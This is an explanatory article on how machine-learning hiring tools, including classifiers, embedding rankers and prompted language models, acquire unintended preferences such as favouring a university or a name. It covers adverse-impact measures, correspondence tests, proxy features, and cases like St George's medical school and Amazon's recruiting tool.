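# Unintended preferences in machine-learning hiring tools: how they arise, why human reviewers miss them, and how audits find them

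## What a screening tool does and what counts as an unintended preference

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before or while a person decides about them. Employers use these tools largely because they receive more applications than anyone can read. Many of the tools use machine learning, so nobody writes out the full list of what makes a good applicant. The tool learns how to score applicants from examples of past or present employees, or from the large body of text a developer used to train a language model.

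Suppose a company wants software engineers and runs two thousand applications through a screening tool. The request names programming skill and experience but does not mention universities. The tool ranks graduates of one university at the top, ahead of other applicants with the same skills and years of work. No manager asked for this, and no programmer wrote a rule for it. The tool has an unintended preference, which is a systematic tendency to favour applicants with some feature that no designer, employer or instruction specified. "Preference" here describes a pattern in the output and does not imply that the software wants or believes anything. The feature can be a university, a first name, a writing style or even one word. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that a résumé-ranking model at Amazon learned to mark down résumés containing "women's".

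### The hiring pipeline

One of those two thousand applicants uploads her résumé, and a program called a parser turns it into fields such as employer, dates, degree and skills. If the parser misreads her layout, a job or a degree can vanish from her record without anyone noticing. A model then computes a score from the fields or the text. The tool either applies a cutoff, below which an application goes no further, or ranks the applicants, in which case the real cutoff is wherever the recruiter stops reading. The remaining applicants form a shortlist. At human review, a recruiter can accept, change or reject the tool's recommendations, and the applicants who pass this stage get an interview.

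The recruiter works from the shortlist and normally doesn't see applicants whose applications the parser garbled or who scored below the cutoff. Most applicants leave the process at these early steps.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report data on the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average. The vendor's model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and in the standard setup a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". About a thousand applications per position, or 41.8%, received that result. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that nobody could review so many applications by hand. This seems fair at such volumes but less so at small ones, since they cite earlier work in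 which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. Some employers saw the result as a yes or no, and others as one of three colours or five tiers.

At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, a person runs the search, and excluded candidates are even harder to trace. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies there. An analyst translates the employer's request into filters and keywords without recording the choices. A commercial platform, TalentClue, then returns a subset of profiles using a matching method that the vendor does not disclose. Nobody records which candidates the search leaves out, so nobody can check whether it excludes some groups more than others. The analyst picks the shortlist without written criteria, and the agency does not systematically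 track what happens to candidates after the employer receives it.

Several companies may have built the parts of one pipeline. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a parser that shows no bias by itself can contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff. For example, a parser might record every university it does not recognise as "other". That harms nobody until a second vendor's model gives "other" a low weight and the employer's cutoff removes the bottom half of applicants. Each vendor could test its own part and find nothing wrong.

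### Three kinds of tool

The tools differ most at the scoring step, and nearly all the research concerns one of three designs.

A **classifier** is a model that learns from examples to sort cases into classes. Each example consists of features, which are recorded properties of an applicant (years of experience, a degree, speed in a game), and a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "was hired" or "was rated highly". Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics took at least 50 of each client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The label therefore meant "is one of the employees this client picked". If the client picked its best performers, the label partly reflected performance, but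 it also reflected whatever else those employees had in common, and the training procedure cannot separate the two.

An **embedding model** converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The tool converts the job description and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close they lie to the job description. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the résumé vector *r* and the job vector *j*:

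$$\text{similarity}(r,j)=\frac{r\cdot j}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert j\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. In their review of the literature, Sharma and Molamohammadi found that variants of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, were used for this sort of parsing and matching. The calculation doesn't need any record of past hiring. But every word in the résumé, including the name of the university, affects the direction of its vector, and the effect of each word depends on the text the developers used to train the model.

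The newest design is a **prompted language model**. The employer gives a general-purpose chatbot model the job description, the résumés and an instruction in ordinary language, such as to score each résumé from one to ten or to choose the best. The employer doesn't train the model, so the instruction is the only specification it writes, and a sentence or two leaves almost everything about how to rank the résumés unspecified. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulates this design with pools of ten résumés competing for four interview slots, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B (all since superseded) as the evaluators.

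A product can combine these designs. For example, it can use embeddings to cut thousands of applications to a hundred, then use a language model to rank those.

### Measuring a preference

A protected trait is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another trait and can stand in for it in a model. Because of proxies, a model can still pick up protected traits after the obvious fields are deleted. The parser in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* sensibly masks personal information before any model scores the résumé, but a graduation year still gives a good idea of someone's age, and a women's college is an even stronger clue to someone's sex.

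To compare groups, auditors start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or advances. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. US guidance dating from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact (the four-fifths rule), normally only if the gap is also statistically significant. The gap in this example is significant, because the standard test gives a *z* of about 2.5, above the required 1.96. If the tool advanced 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be lower, at 0.67, but the sample would be too small to provide strong evidence of a difference. The 0.8 threshold is an American convention, and Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

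An impact ratio compares groups of real applicants, who may differ in qualifications as well as in the trait of interest. A correspondence test avoids this problem by submitting applications that are identical except for one feature and comparing the results. Labour economists developed the method to study human employers. In Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's classic 2004 study, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with African American names. Researchers have since applied the method to software, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes its use on résumé screening with language models. In the engineering example, an auditor would change only the university's name and run the ranking again. If applicants consistently rise or fall, the name is causing the change.

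### Unintended, unjustified and unlawful preferences

Such a test would show that the tool has a preference, but not that the preference is bad. That university may teach an unusually demanding programming course, so that its graduates write better code than other candidates whose résumés look the same. In that case the preference is unintended but useful, and employers buy these tools in large part to find patterns that nobody thought to specify.

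A preference is unjustified when the feature does not improve predictions of job performance beyond the other information the tool has about the applicant. Showing this requires evidence about performance, which neither selection rates nor a correspondence test can provide for a feature like a university, which may carry real information. It is much safer to infer from a correspondence test that a preference for a first name is unjustified, since it is hard to think of a legitimate reason why a name would predict the quality of someone's code.

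Unlawful discrimination is a legal category, distinct from both of the others. The main US statutes, as Sharma and Molamohammadi summarise them, forbid discrimination by race, sex, disability and age. They do not protect alumni of less famous universities. A tool that favours one typeface has an unjustified preference, but in most circumstances a lawful one. If the typeface or the university works as a proxy for race and pushes one group's impact ratio below 0.8, however, the employer must show that the selection procedure is job-related and necessary to the business. A lifting test for warehouse work, for example, may select far fewer women than men and still be lawful if the job consists of lifting. A low impact ratio is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of unlawful discrimination, and it is also a mistake to treat a good ratio as proof that a tool has no odd preferences.

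### What "emergent" means

In machine learning, people call a behaviour emergent when it results from training or use and no one specified it. The university preference is emergent whether it came from fifty favoured employees, from text on the web or from months of recruiters' clicks.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave "bias" a narrower meaning in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), and their usage is still common in writing on fairness. They sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society, through institutional practices or the attitudes of the people who build the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits and design decisions. For example, a screen with room for only ten names in alphabetical order favours Abbott over Zhang. They call bias emergent when it appears only after the design is finished and people are using the system, either because the users differ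 from those it was designed for or because knowledge or values have changed.

Under that scheme, a preference learned from an employer's past hiring is mostly preexisting bias, even though it emerged, in the machine-learning sense, during training. Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of emergent bias would cover a tool that worked tolerably well for the company whose data trained it but failed at another with a different applicant pool, a problem that Sharma and Molamohammadi also raise. An unintended preference can fall under any of the three headings. It is unintended because nobody specified it, whether or not the context of use has changed.

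### How many employers use screening tools

Published figures run from 1% to over 90%, mainly because they count different things.

The most careful survey comes from Austria. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Management* (2025), a report by the country's telecoms regulator, RTR, is based on telephone interviews in late 2024 with a representative sample of 701 businesses with at least 50 employees. About 23% used AI somewhere in recruitment. Most of those used it to write job advertisements, and only a quarter (42 firms, or about 6% of the sample) used it to assess or pre-select applicants. About 70% of the 42 had an outside provider run the system. In Germany, a survey by the industry association Bitkom found that 1% of companies screen application documents and interviews with AI, according to heise online's *HR professionals remain*, an undated news item.

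In the United States, SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, found in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting in December 2025, and 39% used it somewhere in human resources. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. The respondents came from SHRM's own research panel, the results are unweighted, and the report gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" here includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements.

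Official statistics on firms' use of any kind of AI give only a rough ceiling for its use in hiring, because a firm may not know that its recruitment software contains AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% if firms are weighted by the size of their workforce. About 117,000 businesses answered the underlying Census Bureau survey, a response rate of around 10%. The results also depend on the wording of the question, which until November 2025 covered only AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the EU, 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

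Polls of hiring managers give far higher figures, and companies with something to sell run most of them. MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé-writing help, presents a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 73% of them used AI in hiring decisions and 65% said it automatically rejects applicants before a human review. A rival résumé company, Resume Genius, also found close to 80% using AI in 2026, but only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The questions differed, but 65% and 6% are too far apart to rely much on either. Hirevue, a vendor of screening tools, reports in its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that 77% of HR teams use AI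 weekly or daily, for any purpose. The figure of over 90% of US employers, which Bommasani and colleagues take from earlier work, is for "hiring algorithms" that screen or rank applicants, a term broad enough to include simple keyword filters.

Probably still well below half of firms use machine learning to assess applicants, and in Austria two years ago the share was below 10%. The share of applicants assessed this way must be higher, because the largest employers adopt AI most and also receive the most applications, but none of these surveys measures it.

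## How a model trained on past hiring learns a preference

A classifier trained on past hiring decisions estimates what the employer would have done with each new applicant. If the employer's recruiters favoured graduates of one university, an accurate model of their decisions has to favour those graduates too. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is still the standard account of the problem. It explains how each step of building a model, such as choosing an outcome to predict, labelling examples and deciding which features to record, can put a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer could use a model to hide deliberate discrimination, but Barocas and Selbst think the discrimination is almost always an "unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". Since nobody chose it, its source can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court.

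### Labels that record recruiters' choices

Suppose the software company from the earlier example has records of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 200 attended University A and 800 did not. Half of each group is qualified, so the university makes no difference to skill. The recruiters hired as follows:

| | University A | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 400 |
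| Qualified applicants hired | 60 (60%) | 120 (30%) |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 10 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| All applicants hired | 70 (35%) | 140 (17.5%) |

These recruiters were reasonably good at their job. In both groups, they were six times as likely to hire a qualified applicant as an unqualified one. But at each level of skill, they hired graduates of A at twice the rate of everyone else, perhaps because some recruiters went there or because they recognised the name. The company's database marks 210 people as "hired" and 790 as "not hired", without giving reasons. A model trained on those labels can't separate the recruiters' judgement of skill from their preference for A.

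An employer could use performance reviews as the label instead, but these may have the same problem. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report on hiring algorithms for the non-profit Upturn, points out that if the reviews favour men, the model may predict that men are more likely to be high performers.

### Outcomes known only for the people hired

Even if the reviews are fair, they cover only people the company hired. It turned away 320 qualified applicants, 280 of them from other universities, and has no data on how any of the 320 would have performed.

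One way to handle the gap is to count applicants as successes if the company hired them and they did well, and as failures otherwise. If qualified hires do well and unqualified ones don't, the success rate is 60 out of 200 (30%) for A graduates and 120 out of 800 (15%) for the others. The preference is still two to one, because most of the "failures" are people the company never hired. Real employers do something close to this. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a large company whose engineers coded an application as successful if it led to a job offer. Applicants who failed the interview therefore received the same label as those who never got one.

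The company could instead drop the 790 rejected applicants and train only on the 210 it hired. In this example that works, because 60 of the 70 A graduates hired were qualified, as were 120 of the 140 other hires. Both rates are 86%, so the model would find no difference between universities. But the rates only happen to be equal here, and slightly different recruiters would have produced a spurious difference in either direction (the last part of this section gives examples).

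### Small and similar groups of successful employees

Pymetrics marketed its method as more objective than résumé screening, according to Fortune (2026). It could build a model from as few as 50 employees the client had picked. A group that small causes two problems.

The first is chance. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 words and other features, each of which appears in 2% of résumés and has nothing to do with performance. Among 50 successful employees, each feature would appear about once on average. The probability that a given feature appears at least five times by luck is about 0.3%, so about 30 of the 10,000 would. Each would look at least five times as common among successful employees as among people in general, and some might be first names or sports. Engineers have good defences against such flukes. They can penalise the model for using many features, and they can test it on people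 it wasn't trained on, where a fluke should disappear.

Testing a model on new people won't expose a learned preference if they come from the same uniform group. Suppose 30 of a company's 50 employees attended University A because the founder recruited his classmates. The pattern is real and will also appear in any other set of employees from that company, so the model will pass the test and keep its preference for University A.

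### What training rewards

A common measure of how badly a model's predictions fit the labels is the log loss, which training makes as small as possible. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the company hired applicant $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $\hat p_i$ be the model's estimate of the probability of hiring:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log \hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big]$$

For any set of applicants with identical features, the estimate that minimizes $L$ is the share of them that the company hired. If university is the only feature, the model will give A graduates a score of 35% and everyone else 17.5%. $L$ has no term for the reason behind a decision, so any feature that correlates with the label can reduce it, whether the correlation comes from skill, taste or chance.

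The model would still favor applicants from University A even if the résumé revealed exactly who is qualified. It would learn the four separate rates in the table (60%, 30%, 10% and 5%), so attending University A would still double an applicant's score at each level of skill.

How much this matters for other traits depends on how the company turns scores into decisions. Suppose women are 40 of the 200 A graduates and 400 of the 800 others, and the recruiters treated men and women from the same university alike. If the company scored applicants with the simple model, which uses only the university, and selected them by lottery, each with a probability equal to their score, it would expect to select 84 of the 440 women (19.1%) and 126 of the 560 men (22.5%). The impact ratio would be 0.85, the same as under the recruiters, and would pass the four-fifths rule.

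But companies don't normally select by lottery. If this one takes the 200 applicants with the highest scores, it takes all of the A graduates and nobody else. It selects 40 women (9.1%) and 160 men (28.6%), for an impact ratio of 0.32. The scores are the same as before, and the model has no information about anyone's sex. The ratio is this low because most A graduates are men and the cutoff has turned a two-to-one preference for A graduates into an absolute one.

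The model that is also given qualifications does better but still favors A graduates. Its top 200 consists of all 100 qualified A graduates and only 100 of the 400 other qualified applicants. If women in each group are as likely to be qualified as men, the impact ratio is 0.69. The tool would therefore fail the four-fifths rule even though it selects only qualified people and is never given anyone's sex.

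### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the university from the data and retraining the model may not remove the preference, because other details can identify University A's graduates. Suppose home town and alumni club membership together flag 90% of those graduates and 5% of everyone else. The flag covers 220 people, 180 from University A and 40 from elsewhere. If the recruiters ignored the flag itself, they hired 63 of the 180 and 7 of the 40, or 31.8% of everyone flagged. They hired 140 of the 780 people without the flag, or 17.9%.

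The new model learns those two rates. The average score is now 30.4% for people who actually attended University A and 18.6% for people who didn't, so about two-thirds of the original gap remains. With a cutoff at the top 200, University A graduates still get about 164 of the places. The impact ratio for women rises only from 0.32 to 0.43, assuming that the flag is equally common among men and women from the same university.

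*How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) uses the term "redundant encodings" for cases where the information in one column is also present in others. Proxies for protected traits are one example, and *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of zip code and race. Someone reading a list of columns would probably notice a women's college but not a combination of twenty ordinary words that acts as a proxy. Finding such combinations takes formal tests.

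Deleting the proxies as well is a problem because many of them are also useful predictors. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted workers who would stay a long time and found that distance from work was the best single predictor. Distance was also strongly correlated with race. A short commute is a plausible reason to stay in a job, so deleting the column would make the model somewhat less accurate, while keeping it would let residential segregation influence hiring decisions. Deleting every feature with any such correlation would leave very little to predict with, but Barocas says there is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify its use.

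### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented case of software copying biased selection comes from medical school admissions rather than hiring. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first round of screening, in which the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants. He studied how he and his fellow assessors chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. The *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) reports that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the assessors' gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening.

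The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race, according to the editorial.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered how the program worked in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using it. In *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a woman who was not white. The score rose from 19 to 37, and a higher score was worse. This was in effect a correspondence test with a sample of one. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the 15 and three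 points reported by IEEE Spectrum, although its article describes them as points taken off. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. A ministerial answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) confirms that the commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

An official inquiry, an admission by the school and a first-hand witness leave little doubt about the main facts. The case is less useful as an example of machine learning, because Franglen wrote the rules by hand and anyone who read the code could have found the weight on names. It is also debatable whether the preference was unintended. When an internal committee asked about the rules, Franglen replied that they came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

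The editorial concludes that the program introduced no new bias but reflected the bias already in the system. Its high agreement with the panel had persuaded the school's administrators that it could replace human selectors, but that agreement extended to the panel's prejudices. St George's still had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, and the editorial suggests that something worse may have been happening there.

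### Amazon's recruiting tool

The Amazon model that marked down résumés containing "women's" is known mainly from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The article relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

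By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not neutral between men and women for technical jobs. It penalised the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. One person said that it gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Deleting columns has the same problem, and here there were 50,000 of them.

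It isn't clear exactly how the preference arose, because Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models predicted. If they predicted who was hired, a shortage of women among the applicants wouldn't be enough to lower the scores of résumés containing the word "women's". Women would also have to have been hired at a lower rate than men. If the models scored résumés by their resemblance to those of existing engineers, the shortage alone could lower the scores. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes the second explanation and says that presumably few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges.

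Retellings have also simplified the story. Castilla, in *AI is reinventing hiring*, says that Amazon had to scrap the tool after discovering the penalty. Reuters reported that executives lost hope and disbanded the team by the start of 2017, more than a year after the discovery. By then the models were also recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returning results almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. I would be cautious about citing the case as evidence of harm to particular applicants.

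### "Jared" and lacrosse

The most repeated story about these tools involves a résumé-screening model that treated the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong signals of success. Rieke and Bogen gave an early version in December 2018. They wrote that a résumé-screening company had found this pattern in its own model, but they did not name the company or the employer.

Later versions of the story make a stronger claim without adding evidence. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* describes the name and the sport as the two factors most predictive of success, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) describes them as the most determinative of job performance. Neither names the tool. The story is plausible, since a small group of successful employees could easily produce such a pattern, but outsiders can't check how large the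 effect was or whether the tool ever screened a real applicant.

People who have inspected these products and spoken on the record provide better evidence of the same kind of error. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Quartz that John Scott of the consulting firm APTMetrics had examined five résumé screeners and found problems in all five. Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer, found problematic variables in about a quarter of those he looked at, including one that used the word "Africa" as a predictor. Another evaluator found a tool that used the name "Thomas" as a predictor. The products are not named, and employers may be more likely to call in an auditor when they already suspect a problem, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market.

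### When a trained model corrects its recruiters

A model can also be less biased than the people whose decisions it learned from. Cowgill's study is the main evidence for this in hiring. The company in his experiment was recruiting software engineers for one location and trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications. The model used education, work history, skills and the words on the résumé to predict who would get an offer.

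The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment, so Cowgill could see how well candidates performed if the model approved them but human screeners would have rejected them.

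About 37% of these people passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates both the model and the screeners chose, and those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code. They also tended to have unconventional backgrounds. Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, people without referrals and graduates of non-elite colleges.

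How could a model trained on the company's own decisions do this? Cowgill's explanation is that the human screeners were inconsistent. In his theoretical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Call them the favoured candidate, who passes with probability $p_0$, and the overlooked candidate, who passes with a higher probability $p_1$. The recruiter is biased towards the favoured one, but mood or some other irrelevant influence sometimes tips the choice, so the overlooked candidate gets the interview in a share $q$ of cases, where $q$ is at most one half. The data record a success only when someone gets an interview and passes. The trained model therefore learns a success rate of $qp_1$ for overlooked candidates and $(1-q)p_0$ for favoured ones, and it always picks the type with the higher rate. It picks the overlooked type when

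$$qp_1>(1-q)p_0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

If overlooked candidates pass 60% of the time and favoured ones 40%, the threshold for $q$ is 0.4. If recruiters chose the overlooked candidate in 45% of cases, the learned rates are 27% for overlooked candidates and 22% for favoured ones, and the model reverses the recruiters' preference. If they did so in only 30% of cases, the rates are 18% and 28%. The model then picks the favoured candidate every time, which is worse than the recruiters, who made the better choice in 30% of cases. If recruiters always chose the favoured candidate, $q$ is zero and the model copies their bias exactly.

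A larger difference in quality lowers the threshold. If overlooked candidates passed 80% of the time and favoured ones 20%, recruiters would need to choose the overlooked candidates in only a little over 20% of cases. When the two groups are equally good, as with University A, the threshold is one half, and biased recruiters by definition choose the overlooked group less often than that. Noise can therefore reveal that an overlooked group is better, but when the data are labelled this way, it cannot remove an arbitrary preference between equally good groups.

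Under this theory, accuracy on past decisions is also a poor guide to a model's quality. A model fits the data best when the recruiters were consistent, but consistent recruiters provide the least information about the people they passed over. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) suggests that experts may be a particularly bad source of labels for this reason. On this view, the 90–95% agreement at St George's would be a warning sign.

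The experiment deserves some weight because random assignment is rare in this field, but it covers one job at one company. In the March 2020 draft, the sections on the role of noise and on differences between groups of candidates have headings but no text, so the finding about non-elite colleges comes from the abstract and introduction. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the paper among his selected publications.

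The model is also compared with the company's recruiters rather than with an unbiased process. It could mark down graduates of lesser-known colleges and still increase their hiring if the recruiters had marked them down even more. The argument assumes reasonably fair interviews. Cowgill shows that if interviewers undervalue one group's performance enough, no amount of noise in choosing whom to interview will correct the model.

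### Finding out whether a university carries real information

Whether a preference for University A is justified depends on how its graduates perform. Comparing current employees can produce almost any result, even though it is the natural way to check.

Suppose different recruiters assess the same 1,000 applicants, half of each group qualified. These recruiters know University A's courses well and can read its transcripts accurately, so they hire 60% of its qualified graduates and 5% of its unqualified ones. They guess more about graduates of other universities, and hire 30% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. Of the A graduates hired, 60 out of 65 (92%) turn out to be qualified, compared with 120 out of 160 (75%) of the others. Among the people hired, a degree from University A therefore looks like a good predictor of skill, even though applicants from A were no more likely to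 be qualified than the rest.

Suppose instead that they are lax with A graduates, hiring 60% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, but only 30% and 5% of those groups among the others. The figures become 75% and 86%, and attending A looks like a disadvantage. A bigger dataset wouldn't help, because the error comes from who got hired. The company doesn't know how many of the people it rejected were qualified, so it can't correct for the error.

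The most reliable solution is to observe some people whom the usual process would have rejected. The company could interview a random sample of applicants, or randomly override some rejections as in Cowgill's experiment, and then compare graduates of A with similar applicants from elsewhere. This costs money and takes staff time. Cowgill's company set its threshold at 10% partly because its engineers could conduct only a limited number of extra interviews, so the experiment provides no evidence about applicants below that threshold. Interviews also measure only interview performance, so the company would have to hire some of these people to learn how well they do the job.

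Existing differences between recruiters may provide a cheaper test. If applications reach recruiters at random and some recruiters are more open to other universities, the extra people those recruiters hire provide evidence about applicants their colleagues would have rejected. Economists use the random assignment of court cases to judges in the same way. The method fails if recruiters specialise, for example if one handles all the senior applicants.

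Either test needs a measure of performance that isn't affected by where someone studied. A manager who admires University A may give its graduates better reviews for the same work. Blind interviews and work samples avoid this, although they don't measure much of what makes someone good at a job.

Even if A graduates are more likely to be qualified, the model can exaggerate the difference. If 55% of A graduates were qualified and 50% of the others, a score based on the probability of being qualified would favour A graduates by a factor of 1.1. The model trained on the recruiters' decisions favours them by a factor of two.

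## Preferences that language models bring to a résumé

A prompted language model can rank two equally qualified applicants differently because of a university or a name. It was never trained on the employer's hiring records, so it can't have learned this preference from that employer's recruiters. The preference comes with the model, so employers who use the same model with similar prompts can end up favoring the same applicants.

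Developers build these models in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. During post-training, developers adapt the model to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Neither stage needs to include any hiring decisions. When an employer asks for a score from 1 to 10, the model assigns a probability to each possible score, given everything in the prompt. For a résumé $r$, its average score is

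$$E[s\mid r]=\sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,P(s\mid \text{instruction},\ \text{job description},\ r)$$

Any word in the résumé can shift those probabilities. If one university appeared in the pre-training text mostly alongside prizes and successful companies, adding its name to a résumé may raise the average score even if nothing else changes. Post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. The instruction also affects the probabilities, so two employers can get different preferences from the same model by wording their requests differently.

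### University names and prestige

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, all since superseded. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés from 40 occupations, half of them good matches, and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and university. The universities were Ivy League schools, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known colleges. Each model scored every version from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a regression that sets weak effects to zero and treated any remaining effect as a bias.

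The oldest model, LLaMA-1, showed gender bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80%. Both had almost disappeared in the newest models, but university effects were more persistent. The share of occupations with a university effect rose from 20% in LLaMA-3 to 40% in LLaMA-3.1.

These percentages don't show how much the university mattered, but Iso and colleagues also report average effects for groups of occupations. For LLaMA-3.1, none is larger than 0.034 points on the ten-point scale. The model scored graduates of women's colleges slightly below Ivy League graduates, and graduates of historically Black colleges the same as Ivy League graduates or slightly higher. For GPT-4o, nearly every average is zero. Opposite effects in different occupations could cancel out in these averages, but the results are still weak evidence for a general preference for elite universities. The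 study may also have missed gender effects, because its published name lists include Juana and Blanca among the Mexican men and Rodrigo among the women, and such mistakes would dilute any real effect.

Other experiments do find a preference for prestige. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, report that Puutio and Lin ran 2,000 simulated applications through ChatGPT for *First Come, First Hired?* (2025) and found that it favoured elite education. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a university's prestige from its country. Four small or mid-sized models scored identical candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios. Six of these concerned hiring a research scientist, and the rest concerned scholarships, business loans, research grants and public policy proposals. The average scores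 were:

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

Prestige added 0.185 points when averaged over countries, and a US university added 0.126 when averaged over prestige. In the hiring scenarios alone, prestige added 0.160 and a US university added 0.187, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which matters more. A gap of 0.16 would result if about one application in six scored one point higher. That is small, but it could decide who gets an interview when many applicants have nearly the same score.

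Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that the models respond more to prestige than to country. Their table also fits the simpler explanation that the models favour MIT, which scored 0.23 points above the Mexican university, while the other three universities are within 0.08 points of each other. In another experiment, replacing a publication in a little-known journal with one in *Nature* added 1.94 points, far more than the 0.34 for MIT over Guayaquil. Much of that difference may be justified, because publishing in *Nature* is an achievement.

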